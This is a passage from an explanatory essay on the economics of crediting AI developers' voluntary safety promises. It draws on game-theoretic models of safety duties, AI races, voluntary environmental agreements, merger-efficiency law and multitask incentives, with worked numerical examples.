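In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food safety regime that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on suppliers. The suppliers can relax their own checks because they know every restaurant must do a final inspection.

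### Why duties on both firms reverse the result

The same formulas give the outcome for other combinations of duties.

| Minimum for provider | Minimum for specialist | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
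| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |

When the regulator requires 0.5 of the provider and 1 of the specialist, the product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both firms earn more. The firms could have agreed to this privately, but neither could have relied on the other. Once the provider had put in 0.5, the specialist would have earned the most by adding only 0.25. The provider would have foreseen this and held back. Binding duties on both firms prevent this, which is why Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari describe regulation as a commitment device. A duty on the provider alone never backfires in their model, but it lowers the provider's profit, because the specialist gains from the provider's extra work without matching it.

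The last row of the table is the closest to credit for a promise. Suppose the regulator starts with duties on both firms, then waives the provider's because the provider has promised to reach 0.5 anyway. The provider's most profitable choice is then about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up. The product still reaches 1 because the specialist's duty remains, so a regulator who tested only the finished product would see no change. But the provider would have broken its promise and cut its effort by about two-fifths, and the specialist would be making no profit.

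One objection is that the firms could renegotiate how they share the revenue. In the worked example, they choose the split that maximises their joint profit, which gives the provider about 88% of the revenue. The provider then invests 0.245, almost as much as with no rule, but the product still reaches only 0.49. Bargaining therefore protects the provider's effort much better than it protects the product. Simulations of 49,686 games in which firms could invest in performance as well as safety also produced cases of backfiring under each of three bargaining rules. The paper proves that when costs are quadratic, as in the example, some weak duty will backfire whenever both firms would have invested in safety and performance without one.

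### Why Tsoy's model gives a different answer

In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots, a weak duty on the agencies has no effect, and a strict one never reduces the provider's investment. The shape of the costs seems to explain much of the difference, even without the competing firms that Tsoy adds.

In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the provider supplies. If the provider does less, the product gets worse by the same amount and the provider loses revenue. A legal minimum removes that penalty. In Tsoy's model, agencies aim for a fixed total and make up any shortfall themselves, with or without a rule, so a minimum below their target gives the provider no new assurance that a shortfall will be covered.

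The better description probably varies by market. An agency that pays for each chatbot error has a fair idea of how much safety it needs, as Tsoy assumes. A firm whose customers pay more for a better product is closer to the specialist. Neither model is backed by data on this point, and Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that theirs "is not a measure of any existing law".

Tsoy's agencies also see what the provider has done before they decide how much to add, which real agencies may not be able to do. In the example with ten agencies, each agency added the 2.5 units of useful safety data that the provider had held back. If the provider had promised to supply those units and the agencies had believed it, every chatbot would have been 2.5 units short.

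### When the promise becomes a ceiling

A developer can keep its promise in full and still do less safety work than it would have done without credit. In the earlier example, the developer chooses an effort of 8 without credit. If the legislature halves its liability only when it delivers a promised effort of 6, accepting leaves the developer 10 better off than refusing and staying at 8, because it saves on both damages and safety work. Once it has accepted, a seventh unit of effort would cost more than 6 and bring in only 5, so it stops at 6, and an inspector would find it fully compliant.

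A developer that would have hired 130 safety staff can end up with exactly the 100 it promised, because hiring more than 100 would not increase its credit.

A promise acts as a ceiling on effort only within a certain range. If the developer had promised 3, it would still have gone on to 5, because customers, its own losses and the remaining liability justify that much. With liability halved, only promises between 5 and 8 act as a ceiling. If keeping the promise removed all liability, any promise between 2 and 8 would act as one, so a more generous reward lets a low promise reduce effort more.

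Who chooses the number also matters. A developer that could write its own standard and escape all liability by meeting it would promise 2 or less, and deliver 2. Illinois's SB 3444 came close to allowing this, but the liability claims it did not bar would have preserved part of the 6.

The bill's exception for recklessness might have discouraged developers from doing work beyond the protocol. A developer that ran tests it had not promised might have discovered a serious risk, which it would then have had to fix to keep its liability shield. It would have been safer from lawsuits if it had run only the promised tests and not known about the risk. A lawyer asked to approve an optional test would probably notice this incentive.

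### If liability was never a real threat

The fall from 8 to 5 depends on the 6 that the developer expects to save in damages. That figure may be far too high for AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that it is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product liability law. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. A developer might be able to cover a $1 billion accident but not one costing trillions, and once it is bankrupt, its owners lose nothing more if the damage gets worse.

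Suppose that, for these reasons, each unit of effort saves the developer 1 in damages instead of 6. It would choose 3 without credit and 2.5 with its liability halved. If it expected to pay no damages at all, it would choose 2 with or without credit. A shield then lowers effort little or not at all, but only because effort was already low.

Akey and Appel's results fit this account, since they found that the rise in emissions came from the less solvent subsidiaries. A subsidiary with little money could not have paid for a clean-up, so pollution was expensive only because the parent was liable. Once the court removed the parent's liability, no one who could pay was liable. A solvent subsidiary still faced the cost itself, and its parent still lost money when the subsidiary's value fell. The same could hold for an AI company with small reserves and a rich parent, where limiting the parent's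 liability might matter more than limiting the developer's own.

A company that lobbies for a shield from lawsuits presumably expects it to save money. But the savings might come mostly from avoiding legal fees and delays, which don't depend much on how careful the company is. Support for a bill such as SB 3444 therefore shows that lawsuits worry a company, but not that this worry was making it safer.

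### If the company cares about safety for its own sake

Some developers say that safety is the reason they exist. Suppose this is true of the developer in the example, and that it values each unit of safety at 3 in addition to the money. Without credit, it then gains 11 per unit and chooses an effort of 11. With its liability halved, it chooses 8. Its effort falls by 3, the same amount as for the company that cared only about money.

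In this model, sincerity raises a developer's effort but doesn't make that effort less sensitive to liability. It also makes crowding out harder to spot. An outsider who saw the sincere developer's effort at 8 might well conclude that credit had done no harm, since an ordinary developer with no credit would also choose 8.

The result changes if a company's concern for safety takes the form of a minimum standard it refuses to go below. A developer that will not release a model with less than 9 units of safety work does 9 with or without the credit. One with a minimum of 7 drops from 8 units to 7 when it gets the credit. So how strongly a company cares about safety matters less here than whether it has a minimum it will keep to when doing so becomes expensive. A published framework could contain such a minimum, but a company that can rewrite its framework can also lower the minimum.

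### Other assumptions in the example

The cost formula affects how much effort falls, but not whether it falls. If effort cost s³/24 instead of s²/2, the developer would still choose 8 without credit, but it would choose about 6.3 with its liability halved. Effort responds less when the cost of each extra unit rises quickly. This may be the case for a developer that is short of experienced safety researchers and can't easily replace them or hire more.

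The credit lowers effort only if it also cancels damages. Tsoy found that shifting them to the developer's business customers leaves investment unchanged.

A fixed reward leaves effort unchanged if the developer can already pay for all the safety work it finds worthwhile. A developer with only 18 to spend on safety has to stop at an effort of 6, although it would like to reach 8, which costs 32. A fixed, unconditional payment of 14 would cover the difference, and the developer would spend it on safety because the two extra units of effort bring in more than they cost. The payment would therefore raise its effort from 6 to 8, while halving its liability would still lower effort to 5.

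## When can a promise raise effort instead?

A promise can raise a developer's effort if it gives the developer something new to lose by doing less. In the earlier example, a developer gains 8 from each unit of safety work and chooses an effort of 8. Halving its liability in return for a promise cuts both figures to 5. To raise effort above 8, the promise would have to add more than 3 to the gain per unit.

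### Publicity

Publicity could make up the missing 3. Journalists and customers might follow a developer's safety work more closely once it has published a promise, so that each unit of work wins it more business. If the extra business is worth 1 per unit, effort rises from 5 to 6, and if it is worth 4, effort rises to 9. Even 3 would be a large addition, because customers and the developer's own losses together supplied only 2 before the promise. If the legislature had removed all liability, publicity would have to add 6 to restore the original effort.

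The extra business also has to depend on the safety work the developer actually does. If customers reward the announcement alone, the developer gets the same extra revenue however much work it does, so its effort stays at 5.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled how news coverage might make a company's business depend on its safety. In their game, a company earns b whenever a user adopts its product and pays an extra c to make the product safe. Users can follow a news outlet that investigates companies and judges them correctly with probability q. If every user does so, a safe company earns qb − c per user and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b, so safety pays only if c is less than (2q − 1)b. That limit is 80% of b when the outlet is right 90% of the time and 20% of b when it is right 60% of the time. If the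 outlet only guesses, the limit is zero and companies have no reason to be safe.

Users also need a reason to pay for good reporting. If every company were safe, a user would do better to adopt everything without paying for reports. A company could then cut safety work unnoticed. In the simulations, safety collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when reporting or safety work cost too much.

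Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention two cases in which media coverage did change a company's behaviour. Google adjusted a search feature after the feature's advice to put glue in pizza sauce spread online, and OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped departing staff from disparaging it after Vox reported on them. Anyone could read the evidence in both cases, but a journalist would find it much harder to learn whether a safety team had received the computing power its company promised.

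### Credit with a demanding condition

Credit can also raise effort by itself if the authority requires more than the developer would have done anyway. Suppose the legislature halves the developer's liability only if it delivers an effort of 9. Accepting leaves the developer 2.5 better off than refusing and keeping its effort at 8, so it accepts and raises its effort to 9. It would agree to any requirement up to about 9.6.

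Innes and Sam (2008) describe a related result by Maxwell and Decker, who showed that companies may invest more in equipment that makes pollution cheaper to reduce if they expect lighter enforcement afterwards. The company spends the money before it receives the benefit.

The requirement is hard to set. The developer that cared about safety for its own sake chose an effort of 11 without credit, but it would also accept the offer and lower its effort to 9. To raise everyone's effort, an authority therefore has to know roughly what each developer would have done without the credit, and developers have good reason to understate it.

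### The threat of a law

A regulator can also leave liability alone and offer to hold back a new law in exchange for a binding promise. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a law that requires an effort of 10. Without the law, the developer would choose an effort of 8 and get a return of 32. At an effort of 10 its return is 30, so the law would lower its return by 2, or by 1 on average. A binding promise of effort s lowers its return by (s − 8)²/2, so it would promise up to 8 + √2, or about 9.4, to remove the threat.

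The promised effort is more than the developer's current 8 and less than the 10 that the law would require. It should be compared with 9, the average effort expected without the bargain, because the threat of the law would have remained and the developer would have ended up at 10 half the time and at 8 the other half. A promise of 9.2 therefore raises expected effort, while a promise of 8.5 lowers it, even though the developer can truthfully say that it is doing more than before.

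| Chance of the law | Average effort with no bargain | Highest binding promise the developer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.02 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 9.9 |

If the promise is not binding, the developer cuts its effort back to 8 once the bill fails, and expected effort falls from 9 to 8.

The theory comes from environmental economics. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) studied bargains of this kind between a regulator and polluters, treating the chance of a law as fixed. Their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), showed that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that both prefer to waiting to see whether the legislature acts. The agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can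 reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

#### Who gets the better of the bargain

The developer's limit of 9.4 is only the top of the range. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, also worked out the lowest level the regulator would accept. Suppose the regulator thinks 10 is ideal and counts a shortfall as a loss to society of (10 − s)²/2. Waiting for the legislature then has an expected loss of 1, so the regulator would settle for about 8.6 to avoid the risk of ending up at 8. If pushing the bill through also takes time and staff worth 0.5 to the regulator, it would settle for about 8.3.

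Bargaining power determines where in this range the agreement falls. A tough regulator gets close to 9.4, which raises expected effort, while a weak one gets less than 9, which lowers it, even though signing is better for the regulator than fighting for the law. An official's satisfaction with an agreement is therefore poor evidence that it raised effort.

A developer can also weaken the threat of a law by visibly and voluntarily raising its safety effort before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator works harder for a law when there is more to gain from it. Suppose passing the law with probability p takes 2p² of the regulator's effort. If the developer's safety effort is 8, the regulator works until the law has a 50% chance of passing. If the developer first raises its safety effort to 8.5, the law would achieve less, so the regulator stops at 28%. The highest promise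 the developer would accept then falls from 9.4 to about 9.1.

Fleckinger and Glachant found that this tactic benefits the firm only against a regulator that bargains hard. If the regulator cannot sign agreements and has to legislate, a firm's early voluntary work is good for society, and a weak regulator would do better if it were barred from signing agreements. Their results depend on the regulator being able to influence whether a law passes. If it can influence only how strict the law is, the firm's early work does not change social welfare.

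#### Does a stronger threat always help?

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, questioned the usual view that firms do more when a law is more likely. In their model, an industry tries to cut pollution just enough to keep a campaign group from lobbying for a law. Suppose the law would require pollution cuts of 0.5 and lobbying would cost the group 0.02. Under their formulas, if a proposed law has a 5% chance of passing, the industry cuts pollution by 0.1 and the group doesn't lobby. If the chance is 50%, preventing lobbying would take cuts of 0.46, and the industry prefers to do nothing and hope the law fails. At 95%, it cuts pollution by 0.48.

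A developer's voluntary work is therefore an unreliable sign of how much pressure it faces. It may do a little because that is enough to head off a weak threat, or nothing because it is betting that a serious threat won't be carried out.

#### Promises that do not bind

*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) starts from the fact that almost all voluntary environmental agreements lack legal force. The regulator can punish a broken promise only by going back to the legislature, which takes time. The firm keeps its promise only if doing so costs less than the later law would, discounted for the delay.

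In the running example, suppose that breaking the promise revives the 50% chance of a law, and that the delay halves the weight the developer gives to it. The expected punishment falls from 1 to 0.5, and the developer keeps promises only up to 9. It would still sign a promise of 9.4, or of 20, because signing postpones the law. Glachant proves more generally that such a firm will sign any agreement, however strict. Signing an ambitious commitment is therefore not evidence that a developer intends to keep it.

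Binding agreements do much better in Glachant's model, where they always improve on the law because a developer will promise more to avoid paying for lobbying. Suppose the developer could get the law weakened from 10 to 9 by spending 0.5 on lobbyists. Complying with the weaker law would cost it another 0.5, so it would again accept a binding promise of up to 9.4, which is more than the 9 the law would have required.

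A threat can also remain in place after the parties reach an agreement. Stahn (2026) designed such a threat for scallop fishing in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc, France, in *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation*. If the fishers stop cooperating, the authorities impose a moratorium with compensation, then tradable quotas. A tax on fishing capacity deters cheating. In the model, the authorities never have to carry out the threat. Stahn used data from the fishery to illustrate the scheme, not to test whether it works.

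#### When several developers face the same threat

If one developer's promise persuades legislators to drop a bill, its rivals benefit too. Suppose an agreement requires an effort of 9, which lowers each signatory's payoff by 0.5. A developer that expects the others' signatures to be enough can stay at 8 and avoid that loss. One that thinks its absence would revive the bill does better to sign, since the bill would lower its payoff by 1. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that it need not prevent one, because some firms in an industry threatened with a pollution tax still have reason to take part.

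The White House accord is not binding, and it came with little threat of a demanding law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the signatories put the chance of a demanding law at 1%, a company like the one in the example would accept a binding promise of at most 8.2.

### Penalties only for those who promise

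The threat of a law affects developers whether or not they have promised anything. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a narrower penalty that applies only to developers that break a promise to be safe. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

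In their game, two developers race over about 100 rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is faster (1.5 times as fast in most of their examples). If the winner has worked unsafely, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

Without promises, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better than the safe pair if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which is when the risk is below about 33%. When the risk is above about 78%, safe work spreads on its own. Between those levels, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe work spreads because an unsafe developer reaches the prize before a safe one.

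Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and a developer that breaks it loses speed. Either the rival imposes this penalty, which also slows the rival somewhat, or an outside institution does. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty.

At low risk, the most common strategy is to openly refuse the promise and work unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the winning strategy is to promise, work safely with a partner that also promises, punish it if it cheats, and work unsafely against anyone that refuses. A developer that refuses therefore no longer has a slow, safe rival to outrun. At higher risks, developers work safely without promising.

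Allowing promises led to less unsafe work in the middle range of risk than punishment alone, especially when punishing was expensive. It also avoided penalising unsafe work at low risk, where Han and colleagues consider such work beneficial. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties, although weaker penalties worked less well in the middle range.

That result answers one objection to punishing only broken promises, which is that companies will stop making promises. They may keep making them if their rivals would otherwise stop being careful. But the result is not an argument for leniency, because no regulator in the game gives developers credit for promising. A developer benefits from its promise because its rival holds back too.

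The game also leaves out harm to the public. A disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking. Including public harm would shrink the range in which unsafe work is beneficial. The game also assumes that developers always discover cheating and that the penalty slows the cheat down, which a fine might not do. Some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient. The main analysis has only two developers, although Han and colleagues expect the same broad pattern with more.

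An experiment supports the idea that developers would react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race in pairs. The odds that a player chose unsafe work were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk of a personal setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, which does not quite fit the numerical example, where a developer responds to every change in its expected losses. The findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the players were individuals, not companies.

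### What the accord's audits can change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a different race model to the White House accord, which calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Three developers each divide their computing power between making models more capable, safety research and serving customers. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Moving faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies, but the developer takes only a third of that added risk into account.

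A developer in this race accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the total danger built up along the way) by at least 8.3 percentage points. Fear of losing the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. Impatience accounts for the other 0.75, a figure already tripled because the developer counts only a third of the hazard. If one rule set the same pace for all three developers, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a cut of only 0.25 points, because nobody would fall behind. In Gan's main scenario, the racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens this period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

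The accord leaves each developer free to choose its own speed, so the figure of 8.3 does not change and neither does the pace. Its audits could still lead to more safety research. Gan tested this by raising the safety share of computing power at every developer:

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
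| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research makes speed less dangerous, so developers put more computing power into capability research too. Audits could also make safety research more productive. With a 25% gain, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if developers kept their old speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. In this model, successful audits would therefore lead developers to use more computing power for safety but accept a shorter delay.

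One careful developer could not do much alone either. If it cut its capability research almost to zero, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would also break down, because each would gain by speeding up again.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The finding that the accord does not slow the race follows almost directly from the set-up, since the accord changes nothing that affects a developer's choice of speed. Gan also imposes the higher safety shares instead of letting developers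 choose them, so we cannot learn from the model whether audits would raise safety spending.

### Conditions for a promise to raise effort

The results in which a promise raises effort depend on similar conditions. The promise has to go beyond what the developer would otherwise have done, including under any law that might have passed without it. If the developer falls short, it must lose something it values, such as customers, the leniency itself or its lead over rivals, soon enough to affect its decisions. A developer in a race also needs some assurance that its rivals face similar constraints.

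A promise can raise effort in these ways only if somebody notices when the developer falls short, and most of the models take that for granted. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that a firm complies once it has signed, and the developers in Han and colleagues' game always find out when a partner cheats. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues allow observers to make mistakes, and in their model safety breaks down when observers make too many.

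## Why is promised safety harder to credit than promised cost savings?

Competition authorities have judged companies' promises for decades. Rivals that want to merge often claim that the merger will cut costs or improve their products, benefits that merger law calls efficiencies. If the authority believes the claim, it may allow a merger it would otherwise block. It has to decide before the benefit exists, as a regulator does when it credits an AI developer for a promised safety measure.

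### The tests for a promised benefit

The two US competition authorities, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission, explained their approach to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to DOJ and FTC's *Efficiencies in Merger Control* (2025), an efficiency has to pass four tests:

- It is specific to the merger, so the companies could not get it by growing on their own, signing a contract or taking some other less harmful route.
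- An independent party can verify it.
- It prevents the harm to competition, which requires the companies to pass enough of it on to customers.
- It does not come from a harmful cut in output or service.

The first test concerns the baseline, which is what the companies would have achieved without the merger. When Heinz tried to buy a rival baby food maker, it argued that it would gain the rival's better recipes. An appeals court rejected the argument because nobody had considered whether Heinz could develop a comparable product itself. In 2024 the handbag company Tapestry said that buying the owner of Michael Kors would revive that brand. The judge found that Michael Kors was already undergoing a transformation unrelated to the merger.

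Many other claims have failed because they could not be verified. Penguin Random House tried to show that buying the publisher Simon & Schuster would save money, using a model that one of its executives had built in 2020. Some of the model's inputs conflicted with the actual figures for 2021, and nobody independent had verified its projections, so the judge refused to admit the evidence. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, promised six benefits from buying Grail, a developer of cancer tests. One was $140 million of savings over ten years, but Illumina offered no model to show how it had reached that figure. Another was better research, for which its evidence was testimony from its executives. An appeals court accepted none of the six.

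A company may keep even a real saving. When the health insurers Anthem and Cigna tried to merge, the appeals court doubted that lower payments to doctors and hospitals would reach customers, because insurers with few rivals can keep the money. That doubt is consistent with standard price theory, in which a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve lowers its price by only 50 cents when it saves $1 on each unit.

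### How often claims succeed

The DOJ and FTC report that no US court has ever found that efficiencies justified an otherwise anticompetitive merger. Efficiency claims have done slightly better in the European Union. *Efficiencies in Merger Control* (García Pabón, 2025), a background paper for the OECD, cites a study of 31 cases between 2012 and 2023 in which companies claimed efficiencies. The European Commission did not dismiss the claims in eight of them. Most rejections concerned whether the claims could be verified.

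Where efficiencies were accepted, they were usually one consideration among several. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* notes that the Commission has never cleared a merger on the ground that its efficiencies outweighed the harm. In April 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that invite companies to present a "theory of benefit", and it planned to finalise them by the end of the year, according to Macfarlanes' *Unpacking the European Commission's draft new Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026).

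These figures make authorities look harsher than they are, because they clear about 93% of the mergers they review and examine efficiencies closely only in the most troubling cases. Some evidence supports their scepticism about those cases. García Pabón reviews studies of completed mergers and finds that the promised gains often failed to appear or did not last, especially in markets with few competitors. Most of the studies cover American mergers, many of them more than ten years old.

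From 1986, Canada had a more generous rule that allowed a harmful merger if its efficiency gains were greater than the harm. The competition authority had to put a figure on the harm. Companies used this defence in almost every case that reached litigation, and some succeeded with gains that benefited only themselves. Canada repealed the defence in December 2023.

### The same $10 million, spent two ways

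Suppose two companies promise that, after merging, they will spend $10 million on a shared warehouse that cuts their running costs by $15 million. The warehouse leaves them $5 million better off, so they would build it even without the promise. The competition authority can concentrate on whether the companies will pass any of the $15 million on to customers.

Suppose an AI developer promises to spend $10 million on a security system that would prevent $15 million of expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). The developer would have borne $4 million of that harm, and other people the remaining $11 million. The system is worth more than it costs, but the developer loses $6 million by installing it, so once it has received its credit, it does better to break the promise.

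| | Shared warehouse | Security system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total benefit | $15 million | $15 million |
| Benefit to the company | $15 million | $4 million |
| Company's gain from keeping its promise | $5 million | −$6 million |
| What the authority should doubt | Whether customers benefit | Whether the company does it at all |

If the security system works, the public receives its $11 million benefit without anyone having to persuade the developer to pass it on.

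A penalty can make the promise worth keeping if it is large enough or likely enough. With a $10 million fine, the developer installs the system only if the chance of being caught is above 60%. If it stood to lose a benefit worth $50 million, a chance above 12% would be enough. An authority that has approved a merger can rarely threaten to withdraw the approval, so it has to rely on fines and on detecting broken promises.

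Some promised commercial benefits have the same problem as the security system. In 2024 the mobile operators Vodafone and Three told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that merging would let them build a better network. The CMA believed they could build it but was less sure they would want to spend the money over the eight years it would take. It approved the merger after the companies legally committed to completing the network. They also had to hold certain prices for at least three years, since the benefits would arrive late.

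The CMA now considers, as a standard part of its reviews, whether a merged company would have both the ability and the incentive to deliver a benefit, taking account of the benefit's cost and risks and of pressures such as short-term profit targets (*Merger efficiencies*, 2026). If the CMA doubts that a sufficient benefit will arrive, it may accept a remedy that secures the benefit. Any promised benefit can therefore be hard to credit if the company has little incentive to deliver it. Safety measures are especially prone to this problem because so much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. They are also harder to write into a remedy than a phone network, which the authority can check by counting masts.

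### Why the baseline test is harder to pass

A merger can make a cost saving possible for the first time, for example when two companies can fill a large warehouse together but neither could alone. Such a saving passes the first test and is still believable, because the companies could not achieve it before the merger and will want to afterwards.

A promise of safety seldom has this advantage, because a reduced fine or a dropped bill does not usually enable a developer to do anything new. If the developer was already going to install the security system, the credit changes nothing. If it was not, the authority needs some reason to expect that it will now. The exception is a developer short of money, which may need the credit to afford the system.

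The baseline test also has a drawback. In *An equilibrium analysis of efficiency gains from mergers*, Jovanovic and Wey study companies that choose both whether to merge and how much efficiency to achieve. They find that proposed mergers are largely in line with social welfare once the comparison includes what would have happened without the merger. Requiring efficiencies to be specific to the merger does little to select the good mergers, and may even block some of them because companies stop claiming efficiencies at all.

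Something similar could happen with safety. A regulator that credits only new measures gives nothing to a developer that adopted the same measures last year. A developer that expects such a rule has a reason to delay a measure until it can exchange it for leniency. A regulator that credits every measure avoids this problem but grants leniency for safety work that was going to happen anyway.

### Evidence that only the companies have

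Merging companies know more about their plans than the authority does, and they want approval whether or not the benefits they claim are real. Lagerlöf and Heidhues (2004), in *On the Desirability of an Efficiency Defense in Merger Control*, analysed when an authority should take such claims into account.

In their model, the efficiencies from a merger are either high or low. The companies know which, but they can't prove it just by saying so. They have to look for evidence that an outsider can verify, and the more they spend, the more likely they are to find it. Suppose that a high-efficiency merger brings society a gain of 200 and the companies a gain of 200, while a low-efficiency merger brings society a loss of 100. Finding proof with probability τ costs the companies 200τ². Companies with high efficiencies then choose a 50% chance of finding proof and spend 50. Companies with low efficiencies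 spend nothing, because evidence of low efficiencies would not help them.

| Authority's policy | Society's average gain if half of mergers are good | Society's average gain if a quarter are good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block every such merger | 0 | 0 |
| Allow every such merger | 50 | −25 |
| Allow only with proof | 25 | 12.5 |

An authority that expects most mergers of this kind to be harmful should demand proof. A more optimistic authority may do better to allow them all, since demanding proof blocks half of the good ones in this example and makes companies pay for evidence. Lagerlöf and Heidhues show that, in their model, one of three simple policies, including these two, is always best, so an authority gains nothing by giving partial credit for proof.

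Proof can be expensive. Lagerlöf and Heidhues cite a 2003 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which companies facing an in-depth merger review spent an average of €5.4 million on outside advisers and 120 person-weeks of their own staff's time. Only 14% of the companies approached replied, so the true average may differ.

Proof can also be so hard to obtain that companies barely try. If proof cost 2,000τ² instead of 200τ², the companies in the example would settle for a 5% chance of obtaining it and spend only 5. The authority would then block 95% of the good mergers. It would see very little evidence of benefits and might wrongly conclude that few existed. A regulator that demands proof of AI safety could make the same mistake about careful developers.

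Promised safety spending differs from the efficiencies in this model, which are already high or low when the companies apply, so there is a fact to prove. Even an honest developer that promises to spend $10 million on safety next year cannot prove that it will, because it has not yet made the decision. It can prove its present plans, and it can later prove what it did. A policy of giving credit only with proof therefore has to give the credit after the work or be able to take it back.

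Accepting every promise is also riskier for safety than for mergers. In the model, the share of good mergers stays the same even when an authority allows them all. But if a regulator credits every safety promise, developers that needed a reason to keep their promises lose it, and the share of promises kept may fall.

### When effort moves to the task that counts

Even if a regulator can verify part of a developer's safety work, rewarding that part may draw effort away from the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper on paying workers who have several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measures well.

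The same could happen to a developer with two kinds of safety work. It runs tests from an agreed list, which a regulator can count, and it searches for dangers that nobody has listed, which a regulator cannot count. Call the amounts t and u. Both need the same experienced people, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. Suppose the total cost is

t²/2 + u²/2 + tu/2,

and each unit of either is worth 6 to the developer. It does 4 units of each.

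Now suppose a regulator offers credit worth 1.5 for each unit of listed tests. The developer responds by raising its listed tests by half, to 6 units, and cutting its search for unlisted dangers to 3. The regulator can see the increase in testing but not the cut in searching. The public is worse off if a unit of searching prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of listed testing.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage. The equivalent here is a fixed credit that does not depend on the number of tests. It would avoid the distortion but leave the developer at 4 units of each, with no reason to do more of either.

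The argument depends on testing and searching for unlisted dangers competing for the same people. If the listed tests often turned up clues to unlisted dangers, more testing could make searching more productive, and both could rise. The argument also depends on the developer already doing some unmeasured work. A developer that never looked for unlisted dangers has nothing to cut, so credit for testing would make it test more.

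### Savings that the promise does not rule out

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied the related question of when a government should hire a private company to provide a service in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). Their main example is prisons. The government cannot write a contract that covers everything that makes a prison safe and decent, so a private contractor can save money in ways the contract does not forbid, such as hiring less experienced guards.

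Suppose a staffing change costs the contractor 1 to arrange, saves it 5 and makes the prison worse by 8. The contractor gains 4 and goes ahead, although society loses 4. Now suppose an improvement would cost 6 and be worth 10, but the contractor has to ask the government for extra money to cover it. If they split the benefit evenly, the contractor gets 5, which is less than the 6 it would spend, so it doesn't make the improvement. It keeps its contract in both cases.

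A safety promise leaves the same kind of gap. A developer that has promised to monitor its deployed models could use a smaller, cheaper model as the monitor, check only one conversation in a hundred, or leave alerts unreviewed over the weekend. Each would save money without clearly breaking the promise. A regulator could write a more detailed promise, but it would have to know which savings to rule out, and the developer knows its own system better than the regulator does.

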